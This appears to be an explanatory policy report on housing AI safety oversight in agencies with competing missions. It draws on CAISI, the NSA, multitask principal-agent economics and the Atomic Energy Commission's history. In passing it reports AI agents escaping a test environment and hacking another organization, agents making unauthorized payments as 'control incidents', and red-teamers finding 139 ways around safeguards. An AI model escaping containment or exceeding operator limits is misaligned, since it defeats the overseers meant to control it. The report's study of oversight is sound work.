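# Placing AI Safety Oversight in Agencies with Competing Mandates

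## What AI safety oversight does and why it needs a host agency

AI safety oversight is the work governments do to find out how dangerous the most capable AI systems are and to limit the harm they could cause. Most governments have given this work to bodies that already had other duties, such as gathering intelligence, promoting industry or buying AI for the state, and those duties can conflict with oversight. For example, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, the two AI companies announced in early December 2026 that some of their unreleased models had found weaknesses in mathematics behind online encryption, and that they had told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA) knew about the weaknesses. It benefits from weak codes when it reads foreign communications, but it also has to protect American military and intelligence networks, which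 requires strong ones.

The NSA did warn operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption immediately, as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported. Nothing public suggests that it held anything back, though an outsider could not easily tell if it had. Three questions follow. Can a body that also does this kind of work supervise AI development well? How does its access to unreleased models change what it and the developers choose to reveal? Which legal safeguards reduce the conflict?

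On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so an "SI system" in a federal document is any AI system, not necessarily one more intelligent than people. Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on pages of the State and Energy departments. The main American testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its old initials still appear on many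 of its own pages.

### The jobs that make up oversight

Oversight covers at least five jobs: testing models, setting standards, receiving incident reports, investigating incidents, and restricting or blocking a release. One body can do several of these. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares AI with road safety, where one US regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the data and writes national standards. For AI, the US government has divided the jobs among different bodies.

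A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *pre-deployment evaluation* tests such a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Trump turned to the NSA for classified testing of hacking ability in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass a classified threshold and become *covered frontier models*.

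Standards describe how developers should test and contain their systems, and the US federal standards for frontier models are voluntary. On October 16, 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, jointly published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes some of them: a strict list of the network addresses an agent may reach, outside auditors to check the controls, and sign-off by senior leaders before a training run starts or resumes.

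The same document covers incident reports and defines a new category, the "control incident", in which an AI system is the source of the problem rather than the target, as it would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment would qualify, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, but one that an attacker has tricked with planted instructions would not, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. The agencies ask companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA, while cyber incidents that companies must report by law go to CISA. A single event can fall into both categories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test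 environment and hacked into another organization, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*. An event like that could now lead to reports to all three agencies under two sets of rules.

Investigating incidents is a separate job from receiving reports because an investigator needs the power to demand a company's logs and question its staff. A voluntary report contains only what the company chose to include. After the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

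Restricting or blocking a release is the strongest of the oversight jobs, and the one where the law matters most. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licensing requirement. An analysis in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But an existing statute did allow something close to licensing. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic pull two of its models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public one of the two. Trump had just told a different agency to judge which models are dangerous.

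Some of this work happens outside government. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### When one agency's tasks collide

A *mandate* is a task that a law, or an order made under law, gives an agency. An agency has *competing mandates* when doing more of one task can mean doing less of another. The *host agency* is the larger body that contains an oversight office and controls its budget, staff or publications. CAISI's host is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. A *single-mission agency* has the oversight in question as its only statutory task.

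NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists official tasks for CAISI that could conflict. The centre is to evaluate AI systems for risks to national security, but it is also to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These tasks probably don't conflict on most days, but they could when oversight matters, such as when testers find a serious danger in an American model. Publishing the finding would serve the first task, but it would also give foreign regulators an argument that the centre is supposed to resist.

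Most choices an agency makes involve no competing mandates. A small team may have to decide whether to test one model thoroughly or five lightly. Both options serve the goal of finding dangers, so a manager who cares only about that goal can choose based on the evidence. When the choice is between warning the public and keeping an advantage for intelligence or industry, evidence about the danger cannot settle it. Somebody has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, and a single agency can do this without anyone outside knowing that a decision was made.

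*Capture* is different again: an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen to an agency with only one mandate. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), by an American think tank, warned that an AI authority funded by fees could look dependent on the companies paying them and have an incentive to cater to them. Splitting an agency in two would do nothing about that. From outside, though, the two problems can look the same. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared someone might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, the cause could be capture, or a White House that wants both safety and American dominance and has picked one. (Others told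 the news agency that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.)

*Concealment* means withholding a known risk from those who could act on it, and either the overseer or the developer can do it. One possible case followed an October 2024 exercise, run by NIST with the company Humane Intelligence, in which about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the report, and people familiar with the matter said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The evidence is thin, since the sources are anonymous and NIST declined to comment. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers probably learned of the flaws,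 but users and the makers of similar systems would not have been told.

### Why governments use an existing host

Given these problems, the obvious alternative is a new agency devoted solely to AI safety oversight. The Special Competitive Studies Project saw advantages in this option because it would concentrate expertise in one place and keep the mission from being neglected in a busy department. But of the locations it compared, a new agency had the highest setup cost and needed more time, because it could not share an existing agency's lawyers, computer systems or personnel office. Those demands are especially hard for such small offices to meet. Gold puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its funding at under $15 million a year, while the Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart.

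Speed is the most obvious advantage of using an existing agency. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, calling for a voluntary testing framework. In August, officials in existing agencies finished the framework, though they have not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A new agency would probably not have hired a director by then.

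Hosts also bring security clearances. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that some risks are difficult for anyone but the government to measure, such as the risk that a model knows classified information and might leak it. Testing for that requires staff with clearances and rooms where they are allowed to discuss the information. But some officials told Gold that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the testing if it moved there.

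A host agency also already has legal powers that a new body would have to wait for Congress to grant. The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic in June because it already administered export controls. But according to the think tank's memo, the host may press the new office to fit its "pre-existing mandates and capacities", and other agencies may stop seeing the office as neutral.

### What evaluators receive

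*Privileged access* is access to models or findings that the public, and usually other agencies, do not have. In AI oversight, this access can be extensive. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A normal commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal tells a tester little about what the model could do if somebody bypassed its safeguards. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure that ability directly.

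Evaluators may therefore hold a more dangerous tool than any customer can buy, and hold it earlier. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The terms are supposed to limit use and disclosure, but outsiders cannot read those limits because the framework remains unpublished. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

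A hacking tool of this kind is useful for reasons other than safety. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies in July 2025 (Hindustan Times, *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*).

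The Congressional Research Service points out that companies joining the framework may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. A company that answers fully helps the testers, but it also informs a government that may buy the model, use it for espionage or block its sale. The company therefore has reason to think carefully about what it volunteers.

### Who does what in December 2026

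Britain and the European Union have also placed their offices inside larger bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the government's department for science and technology and tests models that developers agree to share. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has legal powers under the AI Act to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

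| Body | Host | Oversight jobs | Other missions of the body or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Unclassified testing; voluntary standards; voluntary incident reports | Speeding up AI innovation; funding the chip industry; resisting foreign rules on US technology |
| NSA (US) | Defense Department | Classified testing; naming covered frontier models; voluntary incident reports | Signals intelligence; protecting military and intelligence networks; using frontier models |
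| CISA (US) | Department of Homeland Security | Legally required cyber incident reports; joint work on standards | Protecting civilian networks; the department's border and law enforcement work |
| Export control officials (US) | Commerce Department | Restricting access to models | Promoting American trade and industry |
| AISI (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing; research on safeguards | Growing the British AI industry; spreading AI in public services |
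| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Testing; serious incident reports; investigating; restricting or withdrawing models | Funding European AI and encouraging its use |

No American row in the table includes investigation. Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to commit crimes, but it doesn't assign anyone to find out why a model acted on its own. Trump has since asked the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, to look at how companies report AI incidents and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027. The task force also has to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence.

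## Why an agency with two goals may neglect one or hide what it knows

One of the task force's two jobs could suffer even if everyone on it is honest and works hard. Economists and legal scholars have explained why, mostly with models of firms and courts that they later applied to government. They describe how an agency can neglect one task and so never learn of a danger, or learn of the danger and keep quiet.

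### Effort goes to the task that others can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' scores in tests of basic skills may drop what the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Critics of test-based pay had made this argument for years, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the conditions under which it holds.

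In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and each extra bit of effort is more of a burden than the last. The employer cannot see effort, only a measurement equal to effort plus random noise. Pay is linear, with a fixed salary plus a commission, *a*, for each unit of measured performance. The noise makes the commission risky, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. The employer picks the commission that maximizes the value of the work minus the worker's burden and the cost of the risk, knowing that the worker will then choose the effort that suits them best.

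Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The best commission is then

*a* = (B₁ − *s* × B₂) / (1 + *r* × σ² × *k*)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, and *s* is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. The denominator accounts for risk, where *r* is how much the worker dislikes it, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and *k* is how quickly extra effort on the first task becomes more burdensome.

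Suppose the first task can be measured perfectly, so the denominator is 1, and let B₁ be 10 and B₂ be 8. If the tasks don't compete for effort, *s* is 0 and the best commission is 10. If each extra unit of effort on the first task takes half a unit from the second, *s* is 0.5 and the best commission falls to 6. If it takes a whole unit and B₂ is 12, the formula gives −2, so the employer should offer no reward for the first task, even though it values that task and can measure it perfectly.

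Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's care. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can shift attention freely between care and speed, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption about most civil servants.

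Congress does not pay agencies by results, but Tirole (1993) argued in *The Internal Organization of Government* that officials respond to career prospects, including promotion and later jobs in industry. These prospects can have the same effect as performance pay if they depend on results that outsiders can see. He thought that formal rewards in government should be weak because agencies have several goals, some of them hard to measure, and nobody has specified how much each one counts. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and "reasonable" is hard to define in advance. An agency is also often the only one doing its job, which makes its performance hard to compare. Tirole gives the example of a national tax service, which can be compared only with those of other countries.

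An AI testing office has the same difficulty. Its evaluations and agreements with developers are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell how thorough the tests were or whether they prevented an accident. If the host agency also promotes AI, it can point to other results, such as new investment, and its leaders may give those more attention.

As a remedy, the economists propose that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest, with stronger incentives for the first. The proof assumes that the employer can group tasks however it likes and that doing two tasks together brings no benefit. The remedy also sorts tasks by how easy they are to measure rather than by mission. An office devoted solely to safety would still have some work that outsiders can count and some that they can't, so it might still run 40 quick evaluations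 when five careful ones would have found more.

### Why secondary goals lose out

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies this theory to American federal agencies, with Congress as the employer and the agency as the worker. Biber, a law professor, predicts that an agency will do too little on a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure. His main case is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber and protect wildlife. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Timber is easy to count, but many endangered species are so rare and secretive that even a diligent agency struggles to tell how they are doing.

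This prediction holds even if the agency has not been captured and wants the same things as Congress, as long as Congress cannot be sure what the agency wants and therefore judges it by results. Replacing the agency's leaders with people who care more about the neglected goal would not solve the problem, because Congress would judge them by the same results.

An agency could look for better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because agencies recruit staff who believe in the main mission, and old habits persist. Congress can also rank the goals in law, as it did when it put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment in the national parks. But that ranking doesn't settle how many roads and hotels a park should have. Similarly, an AI law that put safety first would still leave officials to decide how large a danger justifies how long a delay.

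Biber also shows that no federal agency has just one goal. Congress requires all of them to consider the environment, release documents on request, reduce paperwork and limit the burden on small businesses. A single-mission agency would have these duties too, so creating one would remove the most serious conflicts but not all of them.

### One investigator or two advocates

Even an agency with only one task can run into trouble if it has to collect the arguments on both sides of a decision, such as whether to change the limits on an AI model. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) model the difference between one investigator who looks into both sides and two advocates who each look into one. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate this model and then extend it.

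In AI terms, a decision-maker can loosen the limits on a model, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be good reasons to loosen them and, independently, good reasons to tighten them. If evidence turns up for only one side, the decision-maker goes that way. If it turns up for both or neither, the limits stay as they are. Investigating either side takes effort. A contract cannot reward effort or evidence, because a court could not verify either, so rewards can depend only on the final decision.

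If a single investigator finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and lead to the same decision as finding nothing. The decision-maker therefore can't usefully reward the investigator when the limits stay the same, because one who did no work would get the same reward. But if it rewards only a change to the limits, an investigator who has found evidence on one side has less reason to look into the other, where a discovery could cancel out the first.

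In an illustrative case, searching one side costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding something. Searching one side gives an investigator a 30% chance of bringing about a change, and searching both gives a 42% chance. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the reward for a change must be at least 8.33 to justify it. The investigator then receives 3.5 on average for work that costs 2. With two advocates, each has a 21% chance that the decision goes its way, because it must find something and the other must not. A reward of 4.76 is enough to make each of them search, and together they receive 2 on average. If a search succeeds half the time or more, no reward for a change will get a single investigator to search both sides, because the second search no longer makes a change more likely.

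These calculations assume that nobody can hide evidence. If evidence can be hidden, the single investigator also has a motive to withhold it. An investigator that has found evidence on both sides earns nothing by presenting all of it and 8.33 by presenting only one side. Advocates would hide evidence too, but each has a reason to look for what the other leaves out. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which people can conceal what they know. In that model, a decision-maker who takes reports at face value is more likely to learn the facts when the people reporting have opposing interests.

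Advocates also have drawbacks. When two of them search over a longer period, an early discovery by one can discourage the other. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision-maker can avoid this by having them search in turn, as when spending ministries ask for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But this makes the decision slower or leaves the decision-maker with less information. For AI, where developers may release a new model within weeks, a slow process could easily finish after the decision it was supposed to inform.

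The argument also needs someone above the two advocates to hear both and decide, and it assumes that investigators care only about their reward. A tester who just wants the right answer would search both sides without a special scheme. The comparison leaves out what may be the real danger in a host agency, which is having one advocate with no opponent. If a testing office's budget depends on a department that wants models released, the office may end up collecting the reasons for release, with nobody paid to collect the reasons against.

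### When only the supervisor sees the evidence

In a 1986 paper, Tirole modeled concealment more directly. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy the worker's job is and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can pretend to have none, and the owner cannot tell a supervisor who found nothing from one who is hiding proof.

The worker wants the owner to see proof that the job was hard, but may pay the supervisor to hide proof that it was easy. A worker who stands to lose 100 would pay almost 100. The owner can prevent this deal by offering the supervisor at least as much for the proof, which is expensive, or by changing the worker's contract so that less depends on the proof. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to a supervisor who takes payment not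 to look for proof at all, which leaves no hidden report for anyone to discover later.

Both versions work only if the worker and supervisor can trust each other to keep a secret deal and the owner has no other source of information. For a regulator, the payment might be the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry, and the result would be capture.

An agency with a second mission may benefit from staying silent about what its safety tests find. Its intelligence staff may be able to use a flaw that stays secret, and a clean test result may help its efforts to sell American AI abroad. Laws against bribery and rules about later employment won't remove this incentive, because the benefit comes from the agency's own work.

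### An illustrative agency that finds a flaw

Suppose a testing office finds a flaw in an unreleased model. Telling those who could act on the flaw sets back the host agency's other mission by 5 units. The numbers are illustrative, and the units stand for whatever the agency's leaders care about, such as budget or reputation. Hiding the flaw avoids that loss, but with probability *q* the flaw surfaces anyway and people learn the agency knew, in which case the agency would lose 30 units.

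If *q* is 0.1, the expected loss from hiding the flaw is 3, which is less than 5, so the agency hides it. If *q* is 0.25, the expected loss is 7.5, so the agency discloses the flaw. The agency switches from hiding to disclosing when *q* passes one in six.

Privileged access lowers *q*. When a model is on sale, thousands of customers and researchers might find the flaw. When only the agency has tested it, with the safeguards off and before release, there may be nobody else who could find out. Privileged access therefore helps an evaluator find dangers but also makes it safer for the evaluator to hide them.

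Even a second tester that isn't very good raises *q*. If the flaw has a 10% chance of surfacing by itself, adding a second tester with a one-in-six chance of finding and reporting it raises *q* to 0.25. This works only if the second tester has similar access and is free to speak, so an office that answers to the same department head as the first would not count.

The figure of 30 covers only the agency's own loss and leaves out harm to the public. Suppose that keeping the flaw secret causes expected public harm of 10. At *q* = 0.1, the agency still hides the flaw, because its own expected loss is 3 if it hides the flaw and 5 if it discloses it. The public's losses affect its decision only through the embarrassment it would suffer in a scandal, which may be far smaller than those losses.

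Raising *q* can also discourage testing. Suppose the agency would lose only 10, rather than 30, if a flaw it had never known about surfaced, since it could plead ignorance. At *q* = 0.25, it then loses 2.5 on average from a flaw it hasn't discovered, but 5 from one it has, because it will have to disclose it. The agency would be better off not testing. A rule that punishes only concealment could therefore lead to fewer tests, unless somebody also checks whether the agency is testing.

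### An illustrative developer that decides what to share

The developer faces a similar choice before the agency has tested anything. Suppose telling the agency about a worrying test result is worth 2 to the developer, perhaps because government experts can help fix the problem. But the host might use the information against the developer, for example to block a sale or bargain over a contract, and the developer would then lose 10.

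If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance of reuse, sharing has an expected loss of 3 and a benefit of 2, so the developer withholds the information. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 1, so it shares. The developer shares only if it puts the chance below 20%.

These chances are the developer's own estimates, so an agency that has never misused information can still stop receiving it if developers suspect it might. An agency can also misuse information in secret and keep receiving it for a while. A host with more missions has more ways to use what it learns, so a developer might reasonably estimate a higher chance of misuse for an agency that also buys AI or controls exports than for one that only tests AI. An *information firewall*, a rule that the host may not use safety information for its other purposes, would lower the estimate only if developers believed the host would obey it.

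A legal duty to report also makes sharing more attractive. If withholding carries a 20% chance of a fine of 10, the developer saves an expected 2 by sharing, on top of the benefit of 2, so it now shares even at a 30% chance of reuse. But the duty is easier to enforce for a known incident than for a researcher's hunch, because an investigator can ask for the records of an incident but may never learn of the hunch. Hosts that developers distrust are therefore likely to lose the informal warnings first.

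The two examples affect each other. When developers withhold more, the agency knows of fewer flaws to hide or disclose. If the agency discloses little, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe, the developers are withholding information, or the agency is hiding what it knows.

### The case for combining missions

The strongest reason to keep missions together, which comes from the same theory, is that work on one task can make the other easier. In the formula for the best commission, *s* is then negative, and rewarding the first task improves the second. Biber likewise accepts that an agency performs complementary goals better than conflicting ones.

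Some AI oversight tasks are of this kind. People whose job is to break into foreign networks are well placed to judge whether a model could do the same. An office that helps companies adopt AI may hear about failures that never reach a safety inspector. Specialists are also scarce, and dividing them between two agencies could leave both with too few to test a frontier model properly.

After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the collapse of the American housing market, policymakers reorganized the agencies involved to give each a sharper focus. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, uses a formal model to show that competing missions harm an agency's performance because staff are unsure which goal comes first. But the agency may still do better than two separate ones if the work behind the goals needs coordination. In the model, coordination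 becomes more important under the same conditions that make the confusion more damaging, so an agency that looks badly confused may also lose a lot if it were split.

This theoretical result doesn't show how much coordination AI oversight needs, but it weakens a common inference from past disasters, that combining duties caused them. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* lists the Minerals Management Service, the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear regulator as agencies that had several duties and failed. Since Biber finds that every federal agency has several goals, a list of failures is bound to include such agencies. To show that the combination was to blame, one would have to compare them with similar agencies that had fewer duties.

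Splitting an agency also moves the coordination problem from inside one agency to between several. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, treat coordination as an inevitable challenge when Congress gives related powers to several agencies. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models just after Trump had given the NSA the job of deciding which models were dangerous. In a combined agency, one person would at least have been responsible for both decisions.

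That person could also weigh the two goals against each other. In the example of the hidden flaw, the 5 lost through disclosure may be a real loss to the country, such as the loss of a source of intelligence about a hostile state. If secrecy causes expected public harm of only 2, the country is then better off keeping the flaw secret. A safety agency that counted only public harm would disclose the flaw in both cases, which is right when the harm is 10 but wrong when it is 2. A combined agency could get both cases right if its leaders counted public harm and not only their own embarrassment.

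An agency can also neglect the harm caused by delay. The US Food and Drug Administration has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and get good drugs to patients quickly. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims may be identifiable and their families can complain, but if it delays a good one, few people will ever know that they would have benefited. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that an agency judged by visible accidents will be too cautious. An AI agency whose only task was to prevent harm might hold back a model that would have helped doctors or network defenders, and it would face no penalty for doing so.

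Still, it's far from clear that a combined agency would weigh the goals well. Tirole warns that balancing several goals may not be in an official's own interest, because careers tend to form around one mission. Putting both goals under one head also makes the agency's decisions depend heavily on who that person is. If the head decides badly, there may be no rival agency that knows enough to object.

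### What each side needs to be true

Combining two missions in one agency works better than separating them only if the tasks help each other more than they compete and the agency's leaders have to answer for failures in both. Hidden dangers must also have a good chance of coming to light, so that the leaders cannot quietly sacrifice one goal. The case for combining the missions is stronger if staff are scarce and nobody higher up has time to settle disputes between two separate agencies. Members of Congress and White House officials have little time for this, as Biber notes, and saving time is why they delegate.

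Separation works only if the second body can get its own access to unreleased models and hire people who understand them. If it has to rely on the first body's reports, it cannot raise *q* or collect evidence of its own, and a government that funds both agencies could still learn only what the first one chooses to report. Someone above both bodies must also be willing to hear the disagreement and settle it. The safety body must have some reason to care about the benefits of AI, or at least face an opponent who does.

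An agency's two goals may support each other while it looks for dangers but conflict when it decides whom to tell. An intelligence agency's skill at breaking into computers helps it find flaws in a model, but telling others about a flaw may lead to its repair, and then the agency can no longer use it. Similarly, a promotion agency's contacts with companies help it hear of problems early, but publishing those problems could hurt the companies it is trying to help. Such an agency could be suited to testing a model but not to deciding who hears the results.

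## The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power

For two decades the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) studied the dangers of nuclear reactors and decided what to tell the public about them, while also building nuclear weapons and encouraging companies to build reactors. Congress voted to abolish it in 1974. Historians have since read its internal files, which show what officials knew when they withheld information from the public.

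Much of this evidence comes from J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work. Walker had full access to the records and defends the AEC on many points, although an NRC employee might be expected to judge the old agency harshly.

### Three missions under two laws

Congress created the AEC through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the agency's main functions were to develop and manufacture nuclear weapons and to produce the material for them. The law also encouraged peaceful uses, but these came second. There was no private industry to regulate because the government owned all the fissionable material and the plants that made it. Five commissioners ran the agency, and 18 members of Congress oversaw it through the Joint Committee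 on Atomic Energy. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The AEC kept its weapons work and gained two more missions, encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) attributes the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to fear that the Soviet Union would win prestige by developing civilian reactors first. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

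Regulation got a small share of the agency's people and attention. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) puts the AEC's own workforce at around 7,000 throughout the 1960s. The regulatory staff numbered 339 in 1964 and 540 in 1971. Between 1965 and 1970, their caseload grew about 12 times as fast as their numbers. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent a sixth of their time on regulation. Other offices saw regulation as a backwater, so ambitious staff had little reason to work in it. Those offices also worried that zealous regulators might interfere with their programs, so it suited them to keep the regulators few, isolated and overworked.

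The regulators didn't control safety research either, because its budget belonged to the division that developed reactors. The division's spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, just as utilities were ordering more and larger ones. Government-wide budget cuts were part of the reason, but the division's head, Milton Shaw, also moved money to the fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The commissioners and the Joint Committee both wanted the breeder quickly.

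An early dispute led to some safeguards. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a breeder reactor near Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities settled the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to give Michigan's governor the panel's report. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and the publication of the panel's advice on each reactor. The AEC later stopped its regulators from discussing pending cases with the commissioners in private. These rules made it harder to improperly influence a decision about a particular reactor, but the reactor developers still controlled the research budget.

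### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The AEC began exploding nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada in 1951, and the wind carried radioactive dust over ranches and small towns in Nevada and Utah. The agency assured residents in public statements and pamphlets that the tests did not endanger them. After a series of explosions in spring 1953, thousands of sheep died in southern Utah. Ranchers sued, but lost in 1956 after government witnesses denied that radiation had killed the animals.

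Residents could not check the AEC's measurements of the fallout. A House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the agency had suppressed evidence of harm to sheep and people. In 1982 the judge in the sheep case decided that officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court disagreed. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), another federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn residents and to measure their exposure properly. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices, not because it found the warnings adequate.

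Scientific uncertainty explains part of this, because researchers disagreed sharply about how much harm small doses of radiation did. Walker notes that expert committees had halved their recommended limit for radiation workers by the late 1940s and lowered it again after fallout became a public controversy. But by the early 1940s most scientists had already given up the idea that there was a harmless dose, at least for genetic damage, so uncertainty would have justified a cautious warning rather than a promise of safety.

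The AEC's weapons mission explains its early statements better than the promotion of nuclear power does. The agency wanted to keep testing in Nevada, and secrecy made its assurances hard to challenge. Promoting nuclear power can't have caused the statements, because the AEC didn't have that mission until 1954. The conflict was therefore between weapons and public safety, and separating the promotion of reactors from their regulation would not have helped.

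### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage. Congress used their report, WASH-740, when it debated insurance for reactors. Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and under the Price-Anderson Act of that year the government added $500 million in coverage.

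The insurance program was due to stop accepting new reactors in 1967, so in 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven for an update. Reactors had become much larger, and the results were worse. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths, but the scientists soon decided to leave out casualty figures because they were so uncertain and would cause alarm. They estimated the damage at $17 billion.

AEC officials hoped to offset these figures by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely. They hired a company that studied 1,500 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. A record that short could hardly have supported a lower limit, because if the chance were 1 in 500, there would still be a 5% probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe (0.998^1500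 ≈ 0.05). The company believed the true risk was smaller but couldn't prove it.

The AEC worried that Congress might see no need for the insurance if the worst accident looked mild, and that opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry, would use the figures if it looked terrible. Clifford Beck, the regulator in charge of the update, showed the drafts to an industry committee in January 1965, and its chairman urged him not to release the details. The commissioners heard about the results in March. One of them, John Palfrey, at first wanted to publish them. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on cities but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

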